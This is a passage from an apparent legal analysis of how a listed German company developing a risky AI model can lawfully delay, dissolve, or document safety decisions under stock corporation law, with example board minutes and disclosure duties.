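- It can dissolve the company under section 262, with at least three quarters of the capital represented at the vote.
- It can approve a sale of all the company's assets under section 179a, with the same majority.
- It can change the business object, again with three quarters of the capital, so that the company earns its profit in another field.
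- It can turn the company into a charity, but only if every shareholder agrees.

Shareholders can dissolve the company for reasons of conscience. In its Linotype judgment of 1988, the Federal Court of Justice held that a resolution to dissolve an AG needs no special justification, although a majority may not abuse it to take over the business for less than it is worth.

Dissolving the company may not remove the danger. Under section 268, the liquidators must turn the company's assets into money. The most valuable asset is probably the model, and the highest bidder may be a less careful developer. Deleting the model would destroy value that belongs first to the creditors and then to all shareholders, including those who voted against dissolution. The company could probably delete it without legal risk only if it could pay its creditors in full and every shareholder agreed. A safety clause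 might allow the liquidators to refuse a reckless buyer, but no court appears to have decided whether such a clause still binds a company in liquidation.

The clause would not let the management board close the business either. Unless the articles clearly say otherwise, permission to delay or withhold a system does not include permission to end all of the company's activity.

Directors who believe that the danger is immediate can stop new sales and call a general meeting, which requires at least 30 days' notice. A month without profit would cost about €17 million, much less than the six-month delay. On the plural view, such a pause would normally be lawful because it gives the shareholders, who are entitled to decide, a chance to vote. If they vote to continue, the directors can resign, but they cannot carry out the closure themselves.

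### Recording the reasons

The Stock Corporation Act requires minutes of supervisory board meetings but not of management board meetings. The management board should keep them anyway, because its members may have to prove that they acted with care, and claims in a listed company expire only after ten years. A judge who reads the minutes in 2036 should be able to see what the directors knew in 2026. For the delay, the main entry could read:

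> The board delays the release by six months at an estimated cost of €60 million. It estimates that the delay averts a 5 per cent chance (range 2 to 12 per cent) of an accident that would cost the company €400 million, an expected saving of €20 million. It accepts the remaining €40 million cost to protect people outside the company, who it estimates would suffer €1 billion in uncompensated losses in such an accident. It will review the decision after three months.

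The entry states the commercial reason separately from the concern for strangers, so a court that rejects the second can still see how far the first supports the decision. A board that raised the 5 per cent figure to 15 only to make the calculation favour its decision would lose the protection of the business judgment rule, which requires an honest belief, and would mislead the supervisory board. The minutes should also list the test results, the cheaper measures the board considered, any legal advice, any director's personal interest and the objections of members who voted no.

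On the plural view, it is better to record the €40 million cost of the delay, even if some directors would rather not put it in writing, because the finance department will have calculated it anyway. On the stricter shareholder view, the record would amount to an admission, so a board that wants certainty should ask the general meeting before it delays the model.

A decision to release needs the same care. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes two American cases that show why. In Raine v. OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. In K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for addictive design, after internal documents emerged in which employees described addiction as a product goal. German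 courts order companies to disclose documents much more sparingly, but a German company that sells its models in the United States may have to hand over its records there. If the invented company's board rejects its safety team's advice, the minutes should explain why the board thought the remaining risk acceptable.

Because the company is listed, it must also promptly publish information likely to move its share price, which would probably include a delay that costs 30 per cent of a year's profit. It may wait if it has a legitimate reason and can keep the matter confidential. The announcement can leave out details that would help someone misuse the model, but it must not contradict the minutes. If the board delays the model for safety reasons and blames a shortage of chips, it misleads investors.
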